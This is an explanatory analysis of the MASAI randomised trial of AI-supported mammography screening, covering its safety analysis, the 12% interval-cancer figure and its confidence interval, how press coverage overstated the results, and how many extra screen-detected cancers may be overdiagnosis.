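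A trial with an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority between two equally good methods would have needed more than half a million women. Recruiting them at MASAI's pace would have taken over eight years, and the software would have been long out of date by the end. A target of 100,000 was a reasonable compromise, but a trial of that size can show non-inferiority only if the apparent reduction is 11% or more, whether from chance or a real effect. A successful result will therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit.

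### The safety analysis of 2023

The researchers planned three analyses, ordered by when the outcomes would become known. Screen-detected cancers can be counted within weeks, whereas interval cancers take two years to appear. The first analysis was a safety check, meant to stop the trial if reading most examinations only once had sharply reduced detection.

The researchers set the lowest acceptable cancer detection rate with AI support at 3 per 1,000 women, compared with the usual rate of about 5 per 1,000. They planned to check the rate once 80,000 women had enrolled. They reached that number in late July 2022, extracted the data on 12 September and had a preliminary result about a week later.

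This came late as a safeguard for the participants, because four-fifths of the planned number had already been screened. By the usual calculation, about 33,000 women would have been enough to tell a rate of 3 from a rate of 5 with 80% power. The researchers did watch the recall rate throughout, because a fall below 2.1%, the clinic's average in the six months before the trial, would have been an early warning of missed cancers.

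| | AI-supported group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Recalls | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) |
| False positives | 617 (1.5%) | 614 (1.5%) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers | 184 | 165 |
| In situ cancers | 60 | 38 |

The detection rate with AI support was twice the safety limit, but the limit was so low that a method that missed a quarter of the cancers found by double reading would also have passed. The comparison with the control group is much more reassuring. The detection rate with AI support was 1.2 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5), which makes any substantial loss of screen-detected cancers very unlikely.

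Whether AI support found *more* cancers was less certain at this stage, though there was a fairly strong hint that it did. The p-value was 0.052, just above the conventional limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. If the two methods detected cancer at the same rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. Lång and colleagues describe the result both as 20% more cancers and as a similar detection rate.

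More than half of the 41 additional cancers were in situ. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, raised this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*. He called the study high-quality but noted that some of the extra cancers might be relatively harmless, and wanted to see their grades and biological subtypes. The researchers had planned to describe the cancers in more detail once all the women had been screened.

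In the same collection of comments, Fiona Gilbert, a professor of radiology at Cambridge, took the study to show that one reader with AI is at least as good as two expert readers. The design does not support a conclusion that strong, because MASAI tested single reading mainly on women who were unlikely to have cancer, and most of the cancers found with AI support were in examinations that two radiologists had read.

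Lång and colleagues concluded that the method was safe and that clinics could consider using it to relieve staff shortages. They did so before anyone knew the interval cancer rate, which they had chosen as the trial's main outcome.

### The two later analyses

In the second analysis, Hernström and colleagues (2025) examined screen-detected cancers in all participants and found a clearly higher detection rate with AI support. In the third, Gommers and colleagues (2026) examined the primary outcome, the interval cancer rate, and found that it was non-inferior with AI support.

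The three analyses come from one trial. About three-quarters of the women in the second analysis had already been in the first, so the 2025 result does not independently confirm the 2023 one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that none of the three analyses used breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. The researchers chose interval cancers partly because counting deaths would take far longer and require a much larger trial.

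### Funding and interests

The trial's funding came from the Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and Swedish government funds for clinical research. According to Lång and colleagues, the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Three companies gave technical support: ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI software; Sectra, which makes the image archive; and Unilabs, whose mammography unit in Malmö read the images.

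In the 2023 report, Kristina Lång declared a seat on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers, which makes mammography machines, and a lecture fee from the drug company AstraZeneca. Solveig Hofvind heads the Norwegian screening programme at the Cancer Registry of Norway, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint. The other seven authors declared no competing interests.

Professional roles may matter more than these payments. Lång, who led the trial, also chairs the Swedish screening guidelines and so helps judge whether the country should adopt the method. Four of the nine people who wrote the 2023 report, including Lång, worked at the unit that read the mammograms. Lång and colleagues do not say whether any of the four were among the sixteen radiologists. If they were, some of the people reading with AI support had a personal stake in how well it did and knew which group they were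 reading for.

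## What the 12% figure means

In the AI-supported group, 82 of 53,043 women had an interval cancer, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the control group. Lund University gave these counts when it announced the result, and they match the rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 reported by Gommers and colleagues. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the control group's rate, or 12% lower. In absolute terms, there was about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,700 women screened.

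The 12% represents a difference of 11 women, and counts this small vary a good deal by chance. Even if both groups had received ordinary double reading, their counts would differ by 11 or more in about four out of ten such trials.

### Deriving the confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the counts. The usual calculation uses logarithms because halving and doubling are equally large effects, even though 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is.

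1. The ratio is (82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.879, and its natural logarithm is −0.129.
2. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/82 − 1/53,043 + 1/93 − 1/52,872) = 0.151. The two terms with the numbers of women barely affect the result.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.426 to 0.168.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.65 to 1.18, which is the published interval.

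Given the control group's rate, the confidence interval runs from one fewer interval cancer per 1,600 women to one more per 3,100. Swedish radiologists read about 750,000 screening examinations a year. If the trial's rates held nationwide, AI support would mean about 160 fewer interval cancers a year, with a confidence interval from 460 fewer to 240 more.

### One interval, two answers

The upper end of the interval, 1.18, is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial passed its main test.

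The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support lowers the rate. The planned test for superiority was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

Neither answer means the two methods are equally good. The table shows how often a trial like this would produce a ratio of 0.88 or lower, for different assumed true effects of AI support.

| True effect of AI support on interval cancers | Chance of a ratio of 0.88 or lower |
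| --- | --- |
| 20% more | 2% |
| 10% more | 7% |
| No difference | 20% |
| 12% fewer | 50% |
| 25% fewer | 85% |

The result fits badly with a 20% increase and fairly badly with a 10% increase. It fits well enough with no difference that it would not be surprising if there were none.

### A margin of two cancers

The trial narrowly met its criterion for non-inferiority. With 84 interval cancers in the AI-supported group instead of 82, the ratio would have been 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.21, and the trial would have missed the criterion. It would also have missed it with 91 interval cancers in the control group instead of 93.

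The choice of statistical method matters because the verdict depends on two cases. In the trial's second report, Hernström and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for ratios with the log method used above and p-values with Fisher's exact test. Both methods reproduce the figures in the final paper. An exact method, based on how 175 cancers would divide between two groups of this size, puts the upper end of the confidence interval at 1.196. The trial still passes by this method, but it would have failed with one more interval cancer in the AI-supported group.

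The choice of confidence level makes a bigger difference. Researchers sometimes judge non-inferiority by a 90% interval, because only one end of it matters. Here the 90% interval is 0.69 to 1.13, and by that test the trial would have passed with up to 87 interval cancers in the AI-supported group. In the first report, Lång and colleagues say that they used Fisher's exact test to plan the trial's size, but they do not give the confidence level for the non-inferiority test. They add that they updated the protocol only for clarity and did not change the planned analyses. The published 95% interval meets the stricter standard, so the trial passes whichever level they planned. Even with the looser test, the trial would have had an 80% chance of passing only if the true reduction were nearly a fifth, so the researchers must have been optimistic in either case.

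If AI support really raised the rate by 20%, a result at least as good as the trial's would occur 2.0% of the time. The conventional limit is 2.5%, so the trial passed narrowly. With 84 cancers the figure would have been 2.8% and the trial would have failed, on almost the same evidence. A health service shouldn't treat the first result as proof of safety and the second as a warning, because under both a large increase is unlikely and a small one remains possible.

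### Invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers

Gommers and colleagues also compared the kinds of interval cancer in the two groups. They report these counts "descriptively", meaning they did not use them to test a hypothesis. The table adds confidence intervals, calculated by the log method, and the remaining counts, calculated by subtraction.

| Interval cancers | AI-supported group | Control group | Ratio (95% interval) |
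| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
| In situ | 7 | 4 | 1.74 (0.51 to 5.96) |
| T2+ | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| All except T2+ | 44 | 45 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.48) |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |
| Other invasive | 32 | 30 | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.75) |

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group and 10 fewer that were T2+, so nearly the whole difference was in larger tumours. It also had 16 fewer non-luminal A interval cancers, which are invasive and tend to have a worse prognosis, and slightly more interval cancers of other kinds. If this pattern is real, it matters more than the 12% reduction, because these are the interval cancers that screening most needs to prevent.

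But every confidence interval in the table includes 1. The one for T2+ cancers extends past 1.20, so the trial could not rule out a 20% increase in large interval cancers, which is the increase it was designed to rule out for interval cancers overall. The non-luminal A result is the closest to significance, with a p-value of about 0.11, but it is the most favourable of several comparisons. Dividing 175 cancers in several ways will usually produce a group with a larger difference than the whole.

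Splitting the cancers further by subtype leaves very small numbers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, an article for the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, reports 23 luminal B cancers (sensitive to hormones but faster-growing than luminal A) with AI support and 30 without. In the same order, there were 12 and 16 triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that the most common targeted drugs act on, and 5 and 7 cancers positive for both HER2 and oestrogen receptors. All three differences favour AI support, but the ratio of triple-negative cancers with AI support to those without, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.58.

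Lund University said the interval cancers in the AI-supported group had a "more favourable profile". This claim concerns the mix of cancers, and the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages in the announcement suggest. Non-luminal A cancers made up 57% of invasive interval cancers with AI support and 66% without. Large (T2+) tumours made up 46% of all interval cancers with AI support and 52% without. Chance could easily produce either difference. The university also reported a 19% reduction in large cancers, but the published counts give 21%.

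### The case for a real reduction

A result that is not statistically significant can still be evidence, and there are good reasons to think AI support lowered the interval cancer rate somewhat.

The best reason to think AI support reduced interval cancers is that radiologists using it found 76 more cancers at screening, 338 against 262, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Some of those cancers would presumably have caused symptoms within two years if the radiologists had missed them. Finding them at screening therefore probably prevented at least one interval cancer, unless reading most examinations only once caused the radiologists to miss others that were about to cause symptoms.

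The subtypes also fit this explanation to some extent. According to Hernström and colleagues, screening found 21 more non-luminal A cancers in the AI-supported group (98 against 77), and these grow fast enough that many would have become interval cancers. The same group had 16 fewer non-luminal A cancers between screenings. For luminal B cancers alone, it had seven more at screening and seven fewer afterwards. Each woman appears in either the screening count or the interval count, so the fall in interval cancers isn't just a restatement of the rise at screening.

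The comparisons among interval cancers overlap heavily. A 30 mm triple-negative interval cancer, for example, is counted among all interval cancers, invasive ones, T2+ ones and non-luminal A ones. If chance placed a few more women with such tumours in the control group, all four comparisons would favour AI support. Wendie Berg, a professor of radiology at the University of Pittsburgh, called the results "favorable by every metric" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), but agreement among these four metrics is much weaker evidence than agreement among four separate trials would be.

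How much the result should change someone's opinion depends on what they thought before. For someone with no prior view about how well AI works, the counts give about an 80% chance that it lowers the interval cancer rate. But the earlier estimates, of at most 19% fewer interval cancers from using AI and about 28% more from dropping the second reader, gave good reason to expect a modest effect. Someone who had been 95% confident that the true effect lay between 20% fewer and 25% more interval cancers would, after seeing the MASAI counts, estimate about 5% fewer, with a range from 20% fewer to 14% more and about a 70% chance of any reduction.

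"Non-inferior, with 12% fewer" is also less impressive than it sounds, because the trial could pass only with an apparent reduction of at least 11%. If AI support made no difference, trials that passed by luck would report an average reduction of about 18%. MASAI's 12% is near the minimum, so it is no particular reason to think the researchers were very lucky.

A small reduction in interval cancers is therefore more likely than not, and 12% is a reasonable guess at its size, though probably a little high. A programme considering the method should plan for about the same number of interval cancers as before.

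A much larger reduction in interval cancers is possible. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) describes the DENSE trial, in which researchers offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to women with extremely dense breasts. The interval cancer rate was 50% lower among women offered the scan, whether or not they accepted, and 84% lower among those who had it. MRI can show tumours that are not visible on a mammogram, whereas AI can only help radiologists interpret the mammogram.

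### How the result became a headline

Gommers and colleagues word the findings in their abstract more carefully than the interpretation. In the findings, they give the ratio with its interval and p-value, call the rate "non-inferior" and introduce the subgroups with the word "descriptively". In the interpretation, they list "fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics" among the favourable outcomes without that qualification. In a passage of the full paper that Hall quotes in the first of the two articles, they acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" and call the results suggestive of a potential benefit.

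The publicity left out these qualifications. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* share a summary, evidently from a press release, which says that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". This presents the reduction as an established effect of AI. Including cancers found at screening, more women were diagnosed with breast cancer with AI support (420) than without it (355), but the summary is easy to misread as saying the opposite.

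Readers could take "later diagnoses" to mean late-stage cancers rather than interval cancers. The release adds to this confusion by saying that women screened with AI support were less likely to be diagnosed with "more aggressive and advanced breast cancer". That claim appears to rest on the subgroup counts, none of which showed a statistically significant difference. Even T2+ is a broader category than "advanced" suggests, since it includes a 25 mm tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes, which doctors would class as stage II.

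Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", although most of the interval cancers in the earlier Swedish review could not be seen on the screening mammograms even in hindsight. The MASAI researchers have not yet reported how many of the trial's interval cancers were visible on theirs.

Reports in the medical press varied widely:

- HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) got the main finding right in its headline.
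- The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, published two versions. The headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* claims a reduction that the trial did not establish. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* correctly uses "noninferior", but applies it to "identifying interval breast cancers", which by definition are the ones that screening does not identify.
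- Hall's second article, the one with the interviews, refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates, which is wrong if "significant" has its statistical meaning.
- Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, has a headline that states the opposite of the result, although the article itself reports a 12% reduction. A table in the same article lists 75 and 89 invasive interval cancers "per 1,000 women". Those are the total numbers of cases, so the table overstates the rates about fiftyfold.

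In *MASAI RCT* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, credits its product with contributing to a 12% reduction in interval cancers and 27% fewer aggressive ones. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but some independent experts interpreted the result similarly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement and suggested that AI probably achieves it by picking out subtle lesions. Miranda Gómez added that the effectiveness still needed confirmation. Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, took the trial as part of a "very impressive body of evidence" for using AI with every mammogram. The extra detection and fewer readings can support that argument without the 12%.

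Scientific reviews have mostly been more careful, though not always clear. Sánchez reports the ratio with its interval and concludes only that the rate was non-inferior. Bertolaccini and colleagues describe the 12% reduction as "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design", which conflates the non-inferiority and superiority tests. A reader could easily think the trial had failed to show non-inferiority, when the non-significant result came from the superiority test.

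An accurate headline would be "With AI and far fewer readings, no large rise in cancers between screenings". It mentions the reduction in radiologists' work because "no worse" is good news only when the new method has some other advantage.

### What it would take to confirm a 12% reduction

MASAI was unlikely to show that AI support is superior. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the AI-supported group had 68 or fewer interval cancers, 27% fewer than the 93 in the control group. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial of this size has about a 13% chance of detecting it.

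The usual formula gives the number of women needed in each group for an 80% chance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the interval cancer rates in the two groups, 0.00176 and 0.00155. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of women needed. With the unrounded rates, n is about 570,000 per group, or 1.14 million women in total. Sweden screens about that many women in a year and a half, and recruiting them at MASAI's pace would take nearly 18 years.

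England is now starting a trial closer to this scale. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If half of them had AI-supported reading and the rates were the same as in MASAI, the chance of detecting a 12% reduction would be about 60%. The chance could be higher, because women in England wait three years between screenings and more interval cancers appear in that time.

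Lång told Allegretto that the MASAI team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the screening mammograms. Comparing only the visible ones could give a more precise result, because AI can hardly affect the detection of cancers that don't show on the images, so including them only adds noise. For example, if about 40% of the interval cancers were visible in hindsight, as in the earlier Swedish review, and the whole difference of 11 was among them, there might be 25 in the AI-supported group and 36 in the control group. The ratio would then be 0.69, although its confidence interval, 0.42 to 1.15, would still include 1. For a fair comparison, the reviewers would have to judge the images without knowing which group each woman had been in.

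The team is also running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which it had avoided doing during the trial, so that it can compare examinations with the same risk score. For scores of 1 to 9, the comparison is between one radiologist with AI support and two without it, so any harm from dropping the second reader should show up there. For a score of 10, two radiologists read the images in both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scores and marks. Each comparison will include fewer interval cancers than the whole trial and have a wider margin of error. But if the interval cancer rate in the AI group were lower at a score of 10 and no higher at the other scores, the 12% would be much easier to believe.

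## Are the extra cancers earlier diagnoses or overdiagnosis?

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, a detection rate 29% higher with AI support. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.0021). This is the trial's clearest finding, and Hernström and colleagues reported it a year before the interval cancer result. How the 76 extra diagnoses affected the women is much less clear. Some probably avoided a later and worse diagnosis, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

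### Recalls and false positives

| | AI-supported group | Control group | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04 to 1.37) |

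With AI support, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were seven more false positives. That is very few for so many extra cancers. The European Commission's panel estimated that a second reader adds about 12 false positives for each extra cancer.

The recall totals include women who reported a symptom, whom radiologists may recall regardless of what the mammogram shows. There were 169 such recalls with AI support and 180 without. Recalls for something on the images numbered 941 with AI support and 847 without, an 11% increase calculated from the trial's counts (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). AI support therefore led radiologists to recall more women because of what they saw, but the number of cancers detected rose almost as much as the number of recalls.

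Gommers and colleagues reported a specificity of 98.5% in both groups (p = 0.88). Because more than 99% of the women had no cancer, specificity is roughly 100% minus the false-positive rate. The trial's counts are compatible with between 1.3 fewer and 1.6 more false positives per 1,000 women with AI support. But Hernström and colleagues found a higher false-positive rate with AI support among women aged 60 and over. Programmes that start screening at 50 have a larger share of older women than MASAI did, so they might see a somewhat less favourable balance.

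### The kinds of cancer found at screening

Pathologists grade invasive cancers from I to III by how abnormal the cells look and how actively they divide. Grade I cancers generally grow slowest.

| Screen-detected cancers | AI-supported group | Control group | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03 to 2.19) |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.48) |
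| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | 1.49 (1.09 to 2.03) |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.39) |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | 1.20 (0.74 to 1.97) |
| Luminal A | 166 | 137 | 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51) |
| Non-luminal A | 98 | 77 | 1.27 (0.94 to 1.71) |
| T1 (invasive, up to 20 mm) | 226 | 168 | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.64) |
| T2+ | 44 | 48 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.38) |
| Invasive lobular | 31 | 40 | 0.77 (0.48 to 1.23) |

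Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 58 extra T1 tumours, 45 measured 11 to 20 mm, and tumours of 10 mm or less made up a slightly smaller share of invasive cancers with AI support (38%) than without it (41%). On this point the MASAI figures are mildly reassuring, because a method that mainly added very small tumours would raise more concern about overdiagnosis. In Danish screening, by contrast, the share of tumours measuring 10 mm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9% after AI came into use, according to the 2025 review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

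The tumour grades are less reassuring, since 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade. The AI group also had 18 tubular or mucinous cancers, compared with 9 in the control group. These two uncommon types usually have a very good prognosis.

Hernström and colleagues put more weight on the grades of the in situ cancers. The AI-supported group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, the main form of in situ cancer, and 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. The other nine were intermediate-grade, and the researchers accept that these could add to overdiagnosis. Each group had three low-grade cases. The researchers stress that these did not increase, but with only six cases in all, the true rate with AI support could be between a fifth and five times the control group's.

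Invasive lobular cancer was the only major type that screening found less often with AI support. It tends to be hard to see on a mammogram and is often found as an interval cancer. Hernström and colleagues cite a small Spanish study that also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, but also another study that found no sign that AI gives these cancers lower risk scores. The difference of nine cancers could easily be due to chance. If radiologists miss more lobular cancers with AI support, the missed cancers should turn up between screenings or at the next one.

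The mix of extra cancers changed as the trial went on. In the first analysis, more than half were in situ. In a commentary that Springer Medicine summarised, the Italian screening researchers Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti asked whether these represented overdiagnosis. Subtracting the first report's counts from the final ones shows that, among the roughly 26,000 women screened later, 34 of the 35 extra cancers were invasive.

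Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trusted it more. That is possible, but chance could also explain the difference between the detection ratios in the earlier (1.20) and later (about 1.57) parts of the trial. The change does show that it would be unwise to conclude much from the types of a few dozen cancers.

### Sixty-five more cancers after two years

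The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer between screenings. By the end of follow-up, 420 women in that group had been diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 355 in the control group. The next table, calculated from the counts in the 2025 and 2026 reports, breaks down the difference of 65.

| | Difference at screening | Difference between screenings | Total (AI-supported v control) | Ratio of totals (95% interval) |
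| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-luminal A | +21 | −16 | 141 v 136 | 1.03 (0.82 to 1.31) |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | +32 | +2 | 204 v 170 | 1.20 (0.98 to 1.47) |
| In situ | +23 | +3 | 75 v 49 | 1.53 (1.06 to 2.19) |
| All | +76 | −11 | 420 v 355 | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.36) |

The two groups had almost the same number of non-luminal A cancers in total, but screening found 70% of them with AI support and 57% without (p about 0.03). Earlier detection would produce this pattern, with the same cancers diagnosed more often at screening and less often after a woman notices a lump. The totals are this close partly by luck, since the confidence interval for all non-luminal A cancers runs from 18% fewer to 31% more. The p-value is also weaker evidence because it comes from one of several possible comparisons.

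The other 60 extra cancers were either in situ or in a category made up mostly of luminal A cancers, and there was no matching fall in interval cancers of these types. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, and only 11 surfaced as interval cancers in the whole trial, so finding more of them at screening could hardly have lowered that number. Luminal A cancers grow slowly, and many that screening finds would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years.

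Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish a long lead time from overdiagnosis. A luminal A tumour that would have caused a lump after five years counts as an extra cancer in the AI-supported group, and so does one that would never have caused a lump.

Chance may also account for part of the excess. Random assignment doesn't put the same number of women with cancer in each group, and with totals of this size, a difference of 20 or 30 would be ordinary even if radiologists read every mammogram the same way. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 10 to 120 cancers. But the control group's detection rate was close to the clinic's usual 5 per 1,000, so there is no sign that this group had unusually few cancers.

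One might expect more than 11 of the 76 extra cancers to have caused symptoms within two years if screening had missed them. A simple model for estimating the number assumes that each undetected cancer has the same chance of causing symptoms every year. If the average lead time is L years, the share that would have caused symptoms within two years is 1 − e^(−2/L).

- With an average of three years, the share is 49%, or 37 cancers.
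- With six years, it is 28%, or 22 cancers.
- With ten years, it is 18%, or 14 cancers.

The observed fall of 11 interval cancers looks most like the last of these. But the confidence interval runs from 37 fewer to 15 more, so even an average of three years is barely possible. Any cancers that radiologists missed through single reading would also have made the fall smaller. The modest fall is therefore weak evidence of overdiagnosis.

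Other research suggests that some cancers leave traces on mammograms for years. *AI-mammography systems detect 1 in 5 breast cancer cases 6 years before* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a test of three AI systems on the earlier mammograms of women who later developed breast cancer. At a cut-off that also flagged 10% of women without cancer, the systems flagged up to 19.7% of the future patients six years before diagnosis and 39.3% two years before. Flagging women at random at that rate would catch about 10% of the future patients, or about half of the headline's "1 in 5", but the rest suggests that some lead times could be long. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that AI scores rise over the years in women who develop cancer and stay stable in those who don't. Neither finding rules out overdiagnosis, because a cancer can grow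 slowly for six years and still never cause harm.

### Why the rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the matter

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Gommers and colleagues found a similar advantage across ages and levels of breast density. Hall reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI support and 60.0% without it, though those percentages probably come from few cancers.

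As in the example of 1,000 women, sensitivity rises whether or not the extra cancers needed finding. In the control group, sensitivity was 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%. Adding 76 screen-detected cancers and leaving the interval cancers unchanged gives 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. So 4.6 points of the 6.7-point difference between the groups would have appeared even if all 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosis and AI support had prevented no interval cancers. The remaining 2.1 points come from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If instead all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, sensitivity would have reached 95%.

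The significant p-value for sensitivity is therefore mostly a restatement of the higher detection rate. It does not confirm that interval cancers fell.

Sensitivity by type of cancer is more informative. Based on the trial's counts, AI support raised sensitivity from 57% to 70% for non-luminal A cancers, but only from 82% to 84% for other invasive cancers. For in situ cancers, Allegretto reports a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI support and 91.8% without it, even though AI-supported screening found about 50% more of them. The improvement is concentrated in the faster-growing cancers, for which earlier detection is a more plausible explanation than overdiagnosis.

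### Large tumours from both sources

If earlier detection helps, fewer women should end up with a large (T2+) tumour. The fair comparison counts T2+ cancers found at screening together with those found afterwards. Counting only interval cancers could mislead, because if screening finds a 30 mm tumour that would otherwise have been an interval cancer, the interval count falls but the woman still has a large tumour.

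The AI-supported group had 82 large tumours (44 found at screening and 38 between screenings), and the group without AI had 96 (48 and 48). The rate was 15% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% lower to 14% higher (p = 0.28). The difference favours AI support but could easily be due to chance. The four fewer at screening are probably luck, since AI cannot change how large a tumour is on the day of the mammogram, and better reading should, if anything, find more of the large ones. Any real benefit would have to be in the ten fewer found between screenings.

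A year or two is a short time for such a benefit to show. If radiologists had missed a 12 mm luminal A tumour at one screening, it might still have been under 20 mm at the next. The slow-growing cancers that make up most of the excess have therefore contributed little to this comparison so far.

### How many could be overdiagnosis?

Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI support can find more clinically relevant cancers without unduly adding to overdiagnosis. They point to the extra non-luminal A cancers, including 16 triple-negative cancers with AI support against 6 without it. They also note that most of the extra tumours were small, which should mean milder treatment and a better prognosis. Bertolaccini and colleagues agree, writing that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and node-negative, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". Ignacio Miranda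 Gómez, in a reaction collected by Science Media Centre Spain, also interpreted the results as earlier detection, but noted that the trial had not assessed long-term outcomes.

The argument from subtype is a good one for the 21 extra non-luminal A cancers. The argument from size is weaker, because an invasive cancer that would never have caused symptoms would also usually be small and node-negative. These features suggest that screening found the cancers early in their growth, but not that the cancers would have kept growing.

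Sceptics have argued for decades that mammography leads to overdiagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) describes work by Karsten Juhl Jørgensen and colleagues at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, who argued that screening does not reduce the number of advanced tumours and that a third of the tumours it finds are overdiagnosed. By their reasoning, a method that adds mostly grade I and in situ cancers makes screening worse. Overdiagnosis can cause serious harm because doctors cannot tell which cancers are harmless and have to treat them all. *Should the NHS stop screening patients for cancer?* (Whitaker, 2026), a doctor's column in the New Statesman, describes women having surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy they did not need.

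Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. Whitaker gives three women overdiagnosed for every death that screening prevents. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite four women overdiagnosed for every eight whose lives screening saves, which is one-sixth of Whitaker's ratio. They also cite a British panel that put overdiagnosis at 11 to 19%. *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer*, a review of 19 trials, estimated 17 to 38%, but that range covers screening for several cancers, and only one of the trials had a low risk of bias throughout.

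Much of the disagreement comes from how long researchers wait before counting. Diagnoses rise when screening begins because it finds cancers earlier, and they should fall later, when those cancers would have surfaced. Researchers who count before that fall mistake early diagnoses for overdiagnosis. A London study compared 57,493 women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with 105,653 controls and estimated that 3.7% of the cancers found by the English screening programme were overdiagnosed, according to Queen Mary University of London. Peter Sasieni, who led the study with Stephen Duffy, explained that almost 1% of screened women would have seemed overdiagnosed if the researchers had stopped counting at age 70. After another seven years, three-quarters of that excess turned out to be cancers diagnosed early.

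A new analysis of the original mammography trials supports the lower estimates. *Гипердиагностика при маммографии встречается реже, чем считалось* (Хусаинов, 2026) reports that Sisse Helle Njor of the University of Southern Denmark and colleagues compared the excess cancers in those trials with the pattern of diagnoses over time in Denmark, where regions introduced screening at different times. The trials fitted the Danish pattern, which implies less than 5% overdiagnosis. The headline of Healthcare in Europe's *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening less common than previously thought* (2026) is a little too firm, because the analysis shows only that the trials are compatible with a low figure.

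If 3.7% of MASAI's 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, that would be about 3 cases, while 19% would be 14 and a third would be 25. The overdiagnosed share is probably higher among the extra cancers than among screen-detected cancers in general, because so many of the extra cancers were slow-growing. But the median age in the trial was under 54, so most of these women have decades in which a slow-growing cancer could still cause symptoms. It seems likely that most of the 76 were earlier diagnoses and that a minority, perhaps 5 to 25, were overdiagnosed, though the trial cannot rule out as many as 60.

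### What later screening rounds could show

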